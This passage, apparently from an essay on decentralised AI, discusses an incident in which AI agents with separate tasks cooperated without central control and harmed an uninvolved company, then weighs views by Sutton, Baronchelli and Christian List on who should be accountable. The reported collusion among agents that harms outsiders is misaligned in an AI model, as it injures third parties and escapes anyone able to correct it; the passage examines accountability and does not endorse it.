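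The incident also poses a problem for Sutton's view that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world". The agents had separate tasks, helped each other without a central authority and benefited from it, which is very close to his definition of decentralised cooperation. But their cooperation harmed a company that had no part in it. In an economy, courts and police protect such outsiders, but the agents' society had neither.

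Most of those who want decentralised AI now say something about who should provide that protection. Baronchelli suggests that different institutions should hold different powers, as they do in markets. The philosopher Christian List offers another possibility in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*. He regards companies and states as agents with goals of their own, and the law might come to treat a swarm in the same way, though someone would still have to pay for any harm it caused. Baronchelli's test is whether a person harmed by many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Hugging Face could at least complain to OpenAI, but it is not clear who would have answered if the agents had belonged to fifty companies in twenty countries.
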